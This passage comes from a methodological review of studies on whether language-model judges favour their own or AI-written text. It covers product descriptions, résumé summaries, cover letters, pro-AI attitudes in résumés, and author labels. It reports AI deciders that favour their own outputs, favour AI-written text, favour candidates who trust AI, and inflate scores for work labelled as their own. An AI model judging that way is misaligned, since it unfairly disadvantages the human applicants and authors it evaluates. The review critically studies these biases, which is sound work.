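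Žatuchin turned this comparison into a formal test, using all 75 combinations of writer, chooser and kind of item, with 21,828 valid trials in total. The model splits the rate at which a chooser picks a given writer's text over the human text into four parts:

rate = overall average + writer term + chooser term + own-model premium

The writer term measures how attractive one model's texts are to all the choosers. The chooser term measures how much one model favours model-written text in general. The own-model premium applies only where the writer and the chooser are the same model. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the five own-model rates minus the average of the other twenty. For products, those averages are 78.8% and 77.5%, so the premium is 1.3 percentage points.

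Žatuchin used a permutation test to check whether a premium of that size could easily arise by chance. Five choosers can be paired with five writers in 120 ways, and if it makes no difference that a model is judging its own text, the true pairing is no different from the others. The test calculates the premium for all 120 pairings and counts how many pairings have a premium at least as large as the true one's. For the three kinds of item together, 17 do, which gives p = 17/120, or 0.14.

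| Items | Own-model premium, in points | p | 95% interval | Smallest premium the test would usually detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | +1.3 | 0.24 | −2.6 to 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Papers | −1.0 | 0.74 | −4.6 to 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Films | +5.4 | 0.07 | −1.3 to 12.1 | 8.5 |
| All three | +1.9 | 0.14 | −0.8 to 4.6 | 3.4 |

The last column gives the premium that the test would detect in 80% of repetitions. With all three kinds of item combined, the test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so favouritism that large is probably absent, but a premium of 2 or 3 points could easily exist. The writer's own model was the keenest on the writer's text in 4 of the 15 cases, compared with the 3 expected if every chooser were equally likely to be the keenest.

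Treating the many trials within one combination as separate evidence about favouritism would have led to the opposite conclusion. In Žatuchin's regression on the counts for individual items, which does this, the own-model premium was nearly four standard errors above zero, mostly because of the films. The regression overstates the evidence because the variance of the rates across combinations is about four times what chance in the individual trials would produce. GPT-3.5's unstable verdicts on GPT-4's film summaries are one example of this extra variation. Only 15 of the 75 combinations involve a model judging its own text, and running more trials in each doesn't add to that number.

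The film premium of 5.4 points should be neither accepted nor dismissed with confidence, since the test would have missed a real premium of 5 points on films more often than not. If the premium is real, it may come from the content of the summaries rather than their prose. Žatuchin also analysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one generated passage. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points, and Žatuchin points out that a passage a model wrote itself also repeats information already stored in the model. The same could be true of the films. Each model wrote its summaries from memory, so when it later had to choose, its own summary was the one most likely to match its stored information about the plot. There was almost no premium for products and papers, where the writing models all worked from supplied material.

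### How much position contributed

In the 27 runs where the repository records which slot the model chose, Žatuchin found that position decided a median of 40% of items, with a range of 8% to 84%. The favored slot also varied between runs. Llama picked the first text in 92% of trials when it judged Mixtral's product descriptions, while GPT-3.5 picked the first text in only 11% of trials in one run with GPT-4's film summaries.

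Position habits this strong can look like favouritism or its opposite. Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than it chose those of the other models. But it decided 72% of its own descriptions by position, compared with 26% of the others, which pulled the rate for its own descriptions much closer to 50%. Among the items it decided the same way in both orders, the difference was 2 points in favour of its own text. Mixtral appeared to favour its own descriptions by 12 points, and that difference also disappeared among such items. The records allow this check in only four cases, including these two, and in all four the model's preference for its own text is small or negative once items decided by position are excluded.

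Position bias is less of a worry for the main finding, because each pair was shown in both orders, so the bias can only have weakened the models' measured preference for model-written text. But it may explain some of the differences between models, and the weak results of the preprint's smallest model, Qwen1.5 4B. That model chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 53% of the time, but it picked the first option in 68% of trials in the preprint's position check, so the average may have hidden a preference between the descriptions.

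### A taste that depends on the writer

Apart from the own-model premium, the writer of a description has a large effect that all the choosers share. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. Within each kind of item, the gap between the most and least popular writer was 18 to 26 percentage points, roughly ten times the pooled own-model premium.

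That spread between writers is also evidence against the idea that the models were responding to AI authorship itself. GPT-3.5's descriptions were machine-written too, but they did much worse than GPT-4's. The models seem to have preferred some feature that was more common in GPT-4's text, but nobody has yet identified it in these data. Laurito and colleagues suggest a statistical comparison of the two styles as a next step, and Yu also asked for one. Until somebody makes that comparison, we can't rule out that a human copywriter who wrote in the same way would do as well as GPT-4.

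Žatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question of whether AI systems share a taste bears on that business. A shared taste would arguably be more convenient for such a company, because advice about one system would apply to the others. But the counts are public, so anyone who doubts the premium can recalculate it.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

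All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and shoppers and researchers now use much more capable ones, so it isn't safe to assume that the 89% holds for current models. The preprint gives a slight reason to doubt that greater capability alone removes the effect. Llama 3 chose GPT-4's advertising descriptions 84% of the time in its 8-billion-parameter version and 89% in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Qwen1.5 barely changed between 14 and 72 billion parameters (84% and 83%). But developers also change how they train their models, and comparing sizes within one generation can't capture the effect of that.

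For other model families, Žatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues, presented in 2026, that inferred rules for which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer to use in their answers. Between 79% and 84% of the rules were common to all three. This supports the idea that models agree with one another, but it doesn't show that they prefer model-written prose, because web content varies in substance as well as style.

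Repeating the original design on current models could measure the shared preference, ideally with more than six people per kind of item and with ties treated the same way for people and models. Finding or ruling out a small own-model premium would take a grid with more models. Žatuchin estimates that a five-by-five grid with 200 trials per combination has a 66% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points on one kind of item. Either 3,000 trials per combination or eight models instead of five would raise that chance to 85%, but adding models would take about a sixth as many trials. Including several models from each developer would also show whether models favour texts by other models from the same developer. The original grid had only one such pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and each chose the other's texts slightly less often than the additive model predicts.

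## Descriptions varied together with real merit

An experimenter has to vary both wording and merit to compare their effects on a model's choices, because pairs of identical items differ only in wording. In a *crossed design*, each style of description appears with each level of merit, so good and poor items each come in both plain and polished prose. Wording and merit then vary independently, and a researcher can estimate a weight for each on the same scale.

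Suppose a shop sells a bright lamp and a dim one, and a copywriter prepares a plain and a polished listing for each. A decider compares every listing with the same third lamp, and picks the shop's lamp at these rates:

| | Plain listing | Polished listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dim lamp | 50% | 65% |
| Bright lamp | 73% | 83% |

In log-odds, the first row goes from 0 to 0.6 and the second from 1.0 to 1.6. Polish adds 0.6 for either lamp and brightness adds 1.0 in either style, so the effect of polish is 60% as large as that of brightness. Comparing two descriptions of the same lamp would give the 0.6 but not the 1.0, so there would be nothing to judge the 0.6 against. The four cells also show whether each effect stays the same when the other attribute changes. If polish had helped only the dim lamp, no single number would describe its effect.

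### Putting a price on wording

For products, it is convenient to measure these effects in dollars. If each extra dollar on the price subtracts 0.05 from the log-odds, then a polished description is worth 0.6 / 0.05, or $12, and the extra brightness is worth $20. The lamp with the polished description could cost $12 more than the one with the plain description and sell equally well. Galdin and Silbert's figure of $26 for a better proposal is the same kind of estimate for human employers.

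Dividing by the price effect also makes models easier to compare. Log-odds depend on how decisive a model is as well as on what it values. Sun and colleagues found that on neutral shopping questions, the log-odds of Google's Gemma 3 27B were about five times as spread out as those of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3 4B, so a shift of 0.6 could be large for one model and small for another. But if a model is five times as decisive about everything, its weights for polish and price are both five times as large, and dividing one by the other still gives $12 as the value of the polish.

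The calculation assumes that a dollar matters as much on a $20 lamp as on a $200 one, which is doubtful. Measuring price changes as ratios avoids this assumption. If doubling the price subtracts 1.2 from the log-odds of choosing a lamp, polished wording that adds 0.6 offsets half a doubling on a log scale, or a price increase of about 41%. That is about $8 on the cheaper lamp and $83 on the more expensive one.

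A large price equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on the decider's choices. If each extra dollar lowers an option's score by only 0.01, polished wording that raises the score by 0.6 is worth $60, even though it wins no more choices than it would if price mattered more. Reporting the effects of wording and price separately is safer than reporting only their ratio.

Job applicants usually have no price, so hiring studies need another standard for measuring the effect of a description. They can use the difference between a strong candidate and a weaker one, if they include both.

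### Rewritten résumé summaries

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, began with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Each contained a short summary of the candidate. They removed the summary, gave the rest of the résumé to each of nine language models, and had each model write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They then gave each model the original summary and its own, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and asked which candidate's résumé was stronger.

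The larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82% after controls for the quality of the writing. Self-preference is the share of choices that went to the model's own text minus the share that went to the human text, so an even split would be zero. A model with a self-preference of 67% picked its own summary about 83% of the time, and one with 82% did so 91% of the time. Mistral 7B had a self-preference of 28%, and the smallest model, with a billion parameters, had none.

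The main control is a regression that adjusts for measurable features of the summaries, such as length, tone, pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The largest self-preference was 98% without this adjustment and 82% with it. The reduction is proportionally larger on the log-odds scale, from 4.6 to 2.3, so on that scale the measured features account for about half of the preference.

They don't fully account for differences in content. In one example from the paper, the human-written summary says that the candidate hopes to work in customer service and mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for resolving network issues. GPT-4-turbo's summary of the same résumé mentions a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and experience in education and healthcare. All of these details came from the résumé, which the decider couldn't see. From the summaries alone, only one of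 the two candidates appeared to have a degree, and the decider was instructed to choose on "relevance, skills, and experience". Xu and colleagues left out the rest of the résumé because it was identical for both versions, but without it, a difference in what the summaries emphasized looked like a difference in qualifications.

They also recruited 18 people online to compare pairs of summaries, with three people for each type of pair. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own summaries when people thought the human-written one was better. But the people had a link to the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, whereas the models chose the stronger of two apparent candidates. A summary that crams in every qualification could reasonably make the candidate look stronger while representing the résumé less effectively.

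A second version of the experiment comes much closer to information equivalence. Xu and colleagues asked each model to revise the human summary for clarity without adding skills or achievements or removing anything. The table converts their regression coefficients into the share of choices that would go to the model's own text if the measured features were equal.

| Decider | Own new summary, written from the whole résumé | Own revision of the human summary |
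| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 63% |

The preference shrinks for every model in the table, most for GPT-4o and Qwen, but it remains large. This is better evidence of a presentation effect than the headline figure, though still imperfect, because the revisions sometimes strengthened a claim. One candidate described customer service experience "with an emphasis in personnel and process management", and DeepSeek-V3 changed this to "specializing in". A few models added that the candidate was results-driven. Such phrases are easy to add and give little information about the candidate, but they slightly change the claims as well as the prose.

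These comparisons don't establish self-preference, because each model compared human text only with its own. A general preference for model-written text would produce the same numbers. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own new summaries with another model's, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's more often than its own, by 39 points before controls. DeepSeek-V3 also preferred its own to GPT-4o's, by 28 points, so only DeepSeek-V3 looks self-preferring. With people's judgments as the measure of quality, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

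### What the shortlisting simulation counts

Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. In each run, they took five candidates from one of 24 occupations and entered each candidate twice, once with the human summary and once with the decider's own. The decider then picked four of the ten entries. Entries with its own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked, depending on the occupation. The gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

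How large this is depends on whether the percentages are ratios or differences in percentage points. If they are ratios, between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places went to model-written summaries, compared with the 2 expected by chance. If they are differences in percentage points, like the study's other measures, between 2.6 and 3.5 places did.

The pool contains candidates of different merit, so the simulation is partly a crossed design. But Xu and colleagues counted only how many shortlist places went to model-written and human-written summaries. They could also have counted how often the decider shortlisted a weaker candidate's model-written summary over a stronger candidate's human-written one. This is the harm an employer would worry about. On their measure, a decider that shortlisted both versions of the two best candidates would appear unbiased, while one that shortlisted the model-written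 versions of the best four would appear as biased as possible, even though it had found the four best people.

The same omission affects the proposed remedies. One was an instruction to focus on content quality and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumés. It lowered self-preference from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. The other was a majority vote among the decider and two small Llama models that had little or no self-preference. It lowered self-preference further, to 30% when GPT-4o was the decider and to 23% and 29% for the other two deciders.

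Replacing the two small models with coin flips would have produced much of the second improvement. If two voters choose at random, the third voter's choice wins three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. This halves any preference the third voter has, which would bring GPT-4o from 82% to 41%. But random voters would also halve a preference for the better candidate. The small Llama models may recognise qualifications better than chance, but this needs to be tested before anyone can recommend the vote.

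### Eleven writers, nine deciders and fifty candidates per job

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used a fully crossed design. They chose ten job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and fifty CVs for each. As a rough measure of fit, they compared each CV's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, with the advertisement's. Half of each fifty were strong candidates by this measure. The other half came from the middle of the range, because the models had easily rejected irrelevant CVs in early tests.

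Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. The prompt asked for 350 to 400 words and told the model to leave out anything it was unsure of. Nine of the eleven models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 using only the CV, only the letter, or both. They repeated each evaluation four times, for 414,000 evaluations in all. Because they scored one candidate at a time, position bias didn't arise.

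The writer's advantage is the difference between the score a candidate gets with that writer's letter and the candidate's average over all eleven letters. Dividing it by the gap between strong and moderate candidates gives its price in merit:

| | CV only | Letter only | CV and letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of strong candidates | 4.20 | 6.05 | 4.83 |
| Average score of moderate candidates | 1.95 | 4.16 | 2.71 |
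| Gap between them | 2.25 | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| Largest average writer advantage | none | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Advantage as a share of the gap | none | 24% | 6% |

When only the letter was visible, the most popular writer's advantage over an average one was about a quarter of the difference between a strong and a moderate candidate. The least popular writer, Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.53 points below average, so the gap between the most and least popular writers was about half the difference between the candidates. When the CV was also visible, the most popular writer's advantage over an average one was only 6% of the difference between the candidates.

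If the writers followed their instructions, the letters contained no facts that weren't in the CV. A careful decider who saw both documents therefore had no reason to care who wrote the letter, so the remaining 0.12 is a fairly clean measure of the effect of presentation. When deciders saw only the letter, the writer's choice of facts mattered too, so some of the 0.45 may have been a response to information rather than prose. Xu and colleagues' deciders were in the same position as Pagan and colleagues' deciders who saw only the letter, and their preferences might also be weaker if they could read the whole résumé.

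Favouritism towards a model's own letters was also small. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Pagan and colleagues call this self-preference, but other deciders also scored these letters above average. Subtracting the average advantage given by the other eight deciders leaves about 0.14, 0.08 and 0.02 points, respectively.

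### How many strong candidates lose their places

Particular combinations can have larger effects than the 0.12-point average, so Pagan and colleagues simulated shortlisting 25 of 50 candidates. They ranked the candidates by each decider's scores for the CVs alone, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. They counted how many of the top 25 lost their places once the decider had read both the CVs and the letters.

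When the same writer produced all fifty letters, about 8% of the top 25 candidates, or two people, still lost their places, because the two groups' scores overlap and any new scoring will reorder some of them. In the worst pairing, the top candidates had letters by Llama 3.1 8B and the others had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. Averaged across deciders, this pairing added 7.3 percentage points to the 8% baseline, or 1.8 people. Some deciders did worse than this average. With GPT-4o-mini, three pairings each displaced another 3.2 people.

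These are worst cases, in which every strong candidate uses a poor writer and every weaker one uses a good writer. In an ordinary pool where both groups use a mixture of tools, some of the effects would cancel. The count also treats all displacements alike. Most of the swaps probably happened near the cut-off, where replacing the 25th candidate with the 26th makes almost no difference to an employer, but losing the third-best candidate could matter a great deal. However, real shortlists are often much shorter than half the pool, and the study doesn't cover that case.

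The "strong" candidates weren't especially strong either. On the CV alone, they scored an average of 4.20, and the scoring instructions defined 4 to 6 as relevant background but insufficient specific experience. Nobody in the sample had applied for the job. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their results may not extend to candidates a human recruiter would call excellent.

Employers would want to know which decider is least affected by the applicant's choice of tool. Pagan and colleagues had each decider rank the eleven letters for every candidate, then added up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. By this measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine deciders when they saw only the letters, but the least biased when they also saw the CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most biased when they saw both. Ranks ignore the size of the differences between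 scores, so a decider can look more biased on this measure even as the differences in points shrink. But with the CVs visible, DeepSeek V3.2 was also the most biased and Gemini 3.5 Flash the least on a measure based on the scores. The writer's identity accounted for 4% of the explainable variation in DeepSeek V3.2's scores and 0.4% in Gemini 3.5 Flash's. An employer would have to repeat the test with the documents it gives the model.

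### Is closeness to the job advertisement style?

To find out what the deciders were rewarding, Pagan and colleagues fitted a ridge regression of the scores on 19 features of each letter, including word count, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients to keep them stable when features are correlated. When deciders saw only letters, similarity to the advertisement had the largest coefficient. A letter one standard deviation closer to the advertisement scored 0.83 points higher, averaged over the nine deciders. Readability had the next largest coefficient, at 0.30.

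Pagan and colleagues present these as stylistic cues. That label is reasonable for paragraph count, which all nine deciders penalised, but similarity to the advertisement is harder to classify. A letter can resemble an advertisement for an accountant because the writer copied its phrases or because the candidate is an accountant.

The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the effect, because the regression compares letters for different candidates as well as different letters for the same candidate. Pagan and colleagues defined strong candidates as those whose CVs were closest to the advertisement, and letters based on those CVs will tend to be close to it too. So the 0.83 probably includes some of the reward for being a better candidate. Comparing each candidate's eleven letters only with one another would remove this part.

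GPT-4o-mini's results may help explain the rest. Its letters were the closest to the advertisements, by 0.59 standard deviations, and it had the second-largest writer advantage, 0.44 points, when only letters were visible. When the CVs were visible too, this became a disadvantage of 0.05 points. It seems more likely that the deciders took similarity to the advertisement as a sign of relevant experience, and relied on it less when they could check the CVs, than that they simply liked prose that resembled the advertisement, since that preference should have persisted.

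Use of the advertisement's language was a poor sign of a strong candidate. All eleven writers leaned more towards that language, relative to the CV's, when the candidate was a weaker match. A decider that sees only the letter can't easily tell this padding from a strong candidate's relevant experience. But a cover letter is also supposed to pick out relevant experience, so even comparing letters for the same candidate would mix a legitimate skill with copying. Separating the two would require pairs of letters that report the same experience and differ only in how much of the advertisement's vocabulary they use.

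Pagan and colleagues also argue that there is little "writer fingerprint" beyond the features they measured. When both documents are visible, the job, the decider and its score for the CV together explain 90.6% of the variance in scores. Adding the writer's identity raises this to 91.1%, and adding the text features instead raises it to 91.0%. But these two additions could explain different parts of the variance. To show that the features account for the writer effect, they would have to add the writer's identity after the features and find that it no longer helped. Both increases are small, so neither the writer nor the text features matter much compared with the candidate.

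### The missing human letters

Every letter in this experiment came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how a person who writes her own letter would do. Pagan and colleagues expect her to do worse, based on results from Laurito and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, so they call their displacement figures "almost certainly lower bounds." They may be right, but the decider in those two earlier studies couldn't check a description against a fuller record, and such a record removed most of the writer's advantage in Pagan and colleagues' experiment. Adding human-written letters to the same design would answer the question, and since the CVs already exist, it would mainly require people willing to write the letters.

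It is also uncertain whether applicants who can't pay for access would lose most. Pagan and colleagues argue that these applicants would depend on locally run models, and the two local models in the study were the least popular writers. But both have only about 8 billion parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of where a model runs from the effect of its size. Many commercial chatbots also have free versions, which an applicant without money would probably try first.

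### A stated attitude belongs to the candidate

Some rewrites change what candidates say about themselves. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the introductory paragraph of each of 566 résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one was sceptical and stressed human oversight, one mentioned using AI neutrally, and one didn't mention AI. The rest of the résumé stayed the same.

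The edit adds a claim, so this isn't a presentation effect in the sense used here. An employer can reasonably want to know whether somebody uses AI tools or insists on checking their output. Mao and colleagues argue that the attitude is irrelevant to merit in many jobs, and they found that GPT-4o's preferences were similar even for chefs and fitness workers. But they accept that such a preference can be appropriate in some settings. Their results show that models respond to the claim, but whether a model should respond to it depends on the job.

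The design is still useful, because Mao and colleagues measured the same preference in two ways. First they compared two versions of one person's résumé. Then they compared different people in the same occupation and swapped their attitudes to AI. If Ann beats Ben both when she trusts AI and when she is sceptical of it, the choice depended on the candidates, so the pair counts as a tie. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons that the AI-trusting version won minus the percentage it lost.

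| Decider | Same person | Different people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 19 |

When nothing else differed, the preference decided most of GPT-4o's comparisons, but it had a net effect on only about 6% of the model's choices between different people. Claude 3 Haiku's preference was the weakest of the seven on identical résumés but had by far the strongest effect on choices between different people, so somebody who used the first column to pick a screening model could have picked the one most affected. Haiku may have responded less to the differences between candidates, so the attitude decided more of its choices. The scoring may also contribute, because Mao and colleagues used probabilities where a model supplied them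 and otherwise only its final choices, which affects how common ties are.

Mao and colleagues' results suggest that instructions like the one Xu and colleagues tested can have side effects. When Mao and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism towards AI unless it was evidence of competence, the model's preference for the trusting version over the neutral one reversed, from +37 to −42. Its preference for the version without AI over the sceptical one rose from 13 to 82. A second method asked for separate scores for skills, impact and professionalism, and left attitude towards AI out of the total. This cut the preference for the trusting version over the one without AI from 81 to 14, but the preference for the version without AI over the sceptical one still rose, to 63. A researcher who measured only the bias that the instruction was meant to remove would have missed these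 side effects.

All three hiring studies drew their résumés from the same public collection of 2,484, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a separate group of applicants.

### Prices and quality in shopping

For products, Sun and colleagues measured the two things that a price for wording needs to be compared with. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent 100 products in five versions, from budget to luxury, and give each version a description and a price. A cheap fishing reel had a graphite body and three ball bearings and cost $29.99. The next version up had an aluminium body, six bearings and a sealed drag, and cost $69.99. The five descriptions of each product covered the same attributes and were within five words of each other in length, so that a version wouldn't seem better just because its description was longer.

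GPT-5.4 rated the quality of each version from its description, without seeing the price. Its ratings averaged 30 for the budget version, 55 for economy, 73 for the middle one, 85 for premium and 90 for luxury. The deciders chose between neighbouring versions. In one set of questions, Sun and colleagues held the descriptions fixed and multiplied the more expensive version's price by ten factors between one and two. In another, the prices stayed fixed and the more expensive version had five descriptions of slightly different quality.

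These description variants changed the attributes as well as the wording, so they test whether a model responds to merit, and a model that ignored them would be making a mistake. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered the more expensive version's share of choices by 15 percentage points, while doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44. At those rates, a 27% higher quality rating would offset a doubling of the price. The difference in quality rating between the economy and middle versions is larger than that.

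The deciders were thus fairly insensitive to price, at least in this range, so the price change equivalent to any effect of wording would be large. If a rewording raised a product's share by 5 points, it would offset a price rise of about 26% (a third of a doubling, on a log scale). With a more price-sensitive decider, the same 5 points would offset a much smaller rise.

How models traded off price against quality also depended on the sentence about the shopper's situation that Sun and colleagues added to some questions. They expected an indulgent mood to make people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both changes, 12% showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed one without the other. An estimate of how much money a wording is worth to a model may therefore be wrong for prompts other than the one used to make it.

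The experiment never changes the wording alone. It could add a second description of each version, with the same attributes in a different style, and compare the effect of wording with the effects of the existing changes in price and quality. Allouah and colleagues' shopping study has both a price term and a separate test of altered descriptions, but whether the gain from a new description is a presentation effect depends on whether the description also makes new claims.

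### When wording has no price

Wang's experiment with software tools shows how much the choice of measure matters. When a tool's capacity was too small for the job, a few flattering phrases brought the smaller model back to an even choice. The shortfall had lowered the log-odds of the model choosing the tool by about 1.7, and the praise raised them by the same amount.

But praise couldn't make up for covering the wrong region or language. The models treated coverage as a requirement, whereas a price equivalent only makes sense if the decider will trade one thing for another. Averaging the two cases would give praise a moderate price equivalent that is wrong for both.

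## The same text under different author names

Rewriting a text always risks changing its information, as happened with the résumé summaries. Changing only the stated author avoids that risk because the text stays the same. If an essay scores 6.0 when its filename lists Claude as the author and 5.5 when it lists Chen, the essay itself can't explain the half-point difference. This is a *label effect*, a change in score when only the stated author or source changes.

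Changing only the author's name on a text measures how a judge responds to being told who wrote it. This test can't measure the judge's response to style, because the style is the same under every name. The judge may also have a good reason to treat the two versions differently, since the author's name is itself information.

### One document, six filenames

In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov used four of his own documents, none of them online or written with AI help: an article about junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an economics exam question, and part of a popular book. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either neutral ("Document.md") or labelled the document as from Sergey (Popov's first name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Popov repeated each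 combination 152 times, which gave 10,944 scores. The table shows four of the five preregistered comparisons, in points.

| Filenames compared | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI names against neutral and Sergey | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Judge's own family against rival AIs | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Rival AIs against neutral | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
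| Chen against Sergey | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Changing the author name typically shifted scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and judges did not consistently give higher scores to text attributed to their own model family. These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, but all the scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8. Sonnet used just three values for 76% of its scores, so a shift of 0.1 means it chose a different one of its usual scores slightly more often.

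Sonnet's +0.12 reflects a lower score for the file that named no author, not a preference for AI authors over human ones. The comparison group averages the scores for that neutral filename and for Sergey. Popov's estimates imply that Sonnet scored Sergey and the AI names about equally, both roughly 0.25 points above neutral.

### Effects that cancel in the average

The averages also hide large differences between documents. The next table splits up the own-family comparison.

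| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Chess article | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |

Testing Sonnet only on the exam answer would suggest that it strongly favours its own family, while testing it only on the book would suggest the opposite. The average of −0.10 is close to the result for only one of the four documents.

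Sonnet's average effect is also a poor guide to other documents. Popov's standard error of 0.02 is right for these four texts, because the models scored each one many times. But Sonnet's effects on the four texts have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the average has a standard error of about 0.30 as an estimate for documents in general, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.1 to +0.9. More repetitions wouldn't narrow that interval because they don't add documents, just as more trials per combination didn't add models to Žatuchin's analysis. Gemini's premium is much smaller but nearly the same on every document, so there is better evidence that it applies to other documents.

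Averaging scores across documents can also hide discrimination. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under the name Chen than under Sergey, and the book 0.35 points lower. The difference averages out to almost nothing across the four documents, but it still affects an author who submits only one.

Popov's second study tested whether four unusual documents had caused this. Three AI models each wrote texts from the same 30 briefs, and the three judges scored the 90 texts under eight filenames, 12 times each. For GPT and Gemini, a bit over 60% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts. For Sonnet, only 18% was, so most of its label effect depended on the text. These shares are close to those for the human-written documents.

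Some of this variation may occur with any change to the prompt, whether or not it names an author. The second study included a filename ending in "v2", which could help test this. If "v2" moves the scores of individual texts as much as "from Chen" does, the names aren't the cause.

The label effect also depends on how the judge receives the text. In the main experiments, Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service he used to reach the models removed the names of uploaded files. In a side test with Sonnet and the exam answer, the "Claude" label added 0.69 points in that setup. When Popov pasted the text into Claude's own software instead, the label added 0.01, and when he uploaded the file there, it subtracted 0.28. The test covered only one model and one document, and switching software changed the effect more than uploading the file did. Still, an organisation checking its own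 judge for a label effect should test it in the setup it uses.

### Telling a judge that the work is its own

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a much larger own-label effect. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models wrote no prose whose style could identify them, although a simple classifier could still tell which model had made a selection about half the time. The same models then scored selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompts presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

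The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The true source made a difference of only 0.02, which was likely because Chae and colleagues had paired each judge's own selections with others that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The 0.02 confirms that the matching worked, but it is not evidence of whether judges favour their own work.

Comparing the labelled scores with the earlier unlabelled ones shows where the 0.43 came from. Six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" selections, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for "other" selections by 0.34 and left those for its "own" almost unchanged, so comparing only the "own" label with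 no label would have shown almost no bias.

Chae and colleagues then repeated the test on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. Here the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12, which general favouritism wouldn't predict.

Popov's judges may have responded less to their own family's name because a filename is a weaker cue. A judge can take "from Claude" to mean its own work only if it identifies itself as Claude, and it could also read the phrase to mean that Claude only proofread or sent the file. A model's reputation could also affect how a judge responds to its name, which Chae and colleagues avoided by naming no model.

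*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model's reputation strongly affects how its writing is judged. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post for ten titles. They then picked the best post for each title and rated all of them, with no author labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time without labels and 11% with true labels. Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's.

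Saraf and colleagues report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in these choices and up to 12 in the ratings. The 50-point shift is hard to attribute to any one label, because all three labels changed together and the posts competed for the same votes. They also say that judges favoured the posts they believed to be their own, but one of their results conflicts with this. When Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's name and Gemini's posts carried Claude's, Claude still gave 54% of its votes to the posts it had written.

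### Human and AI labels

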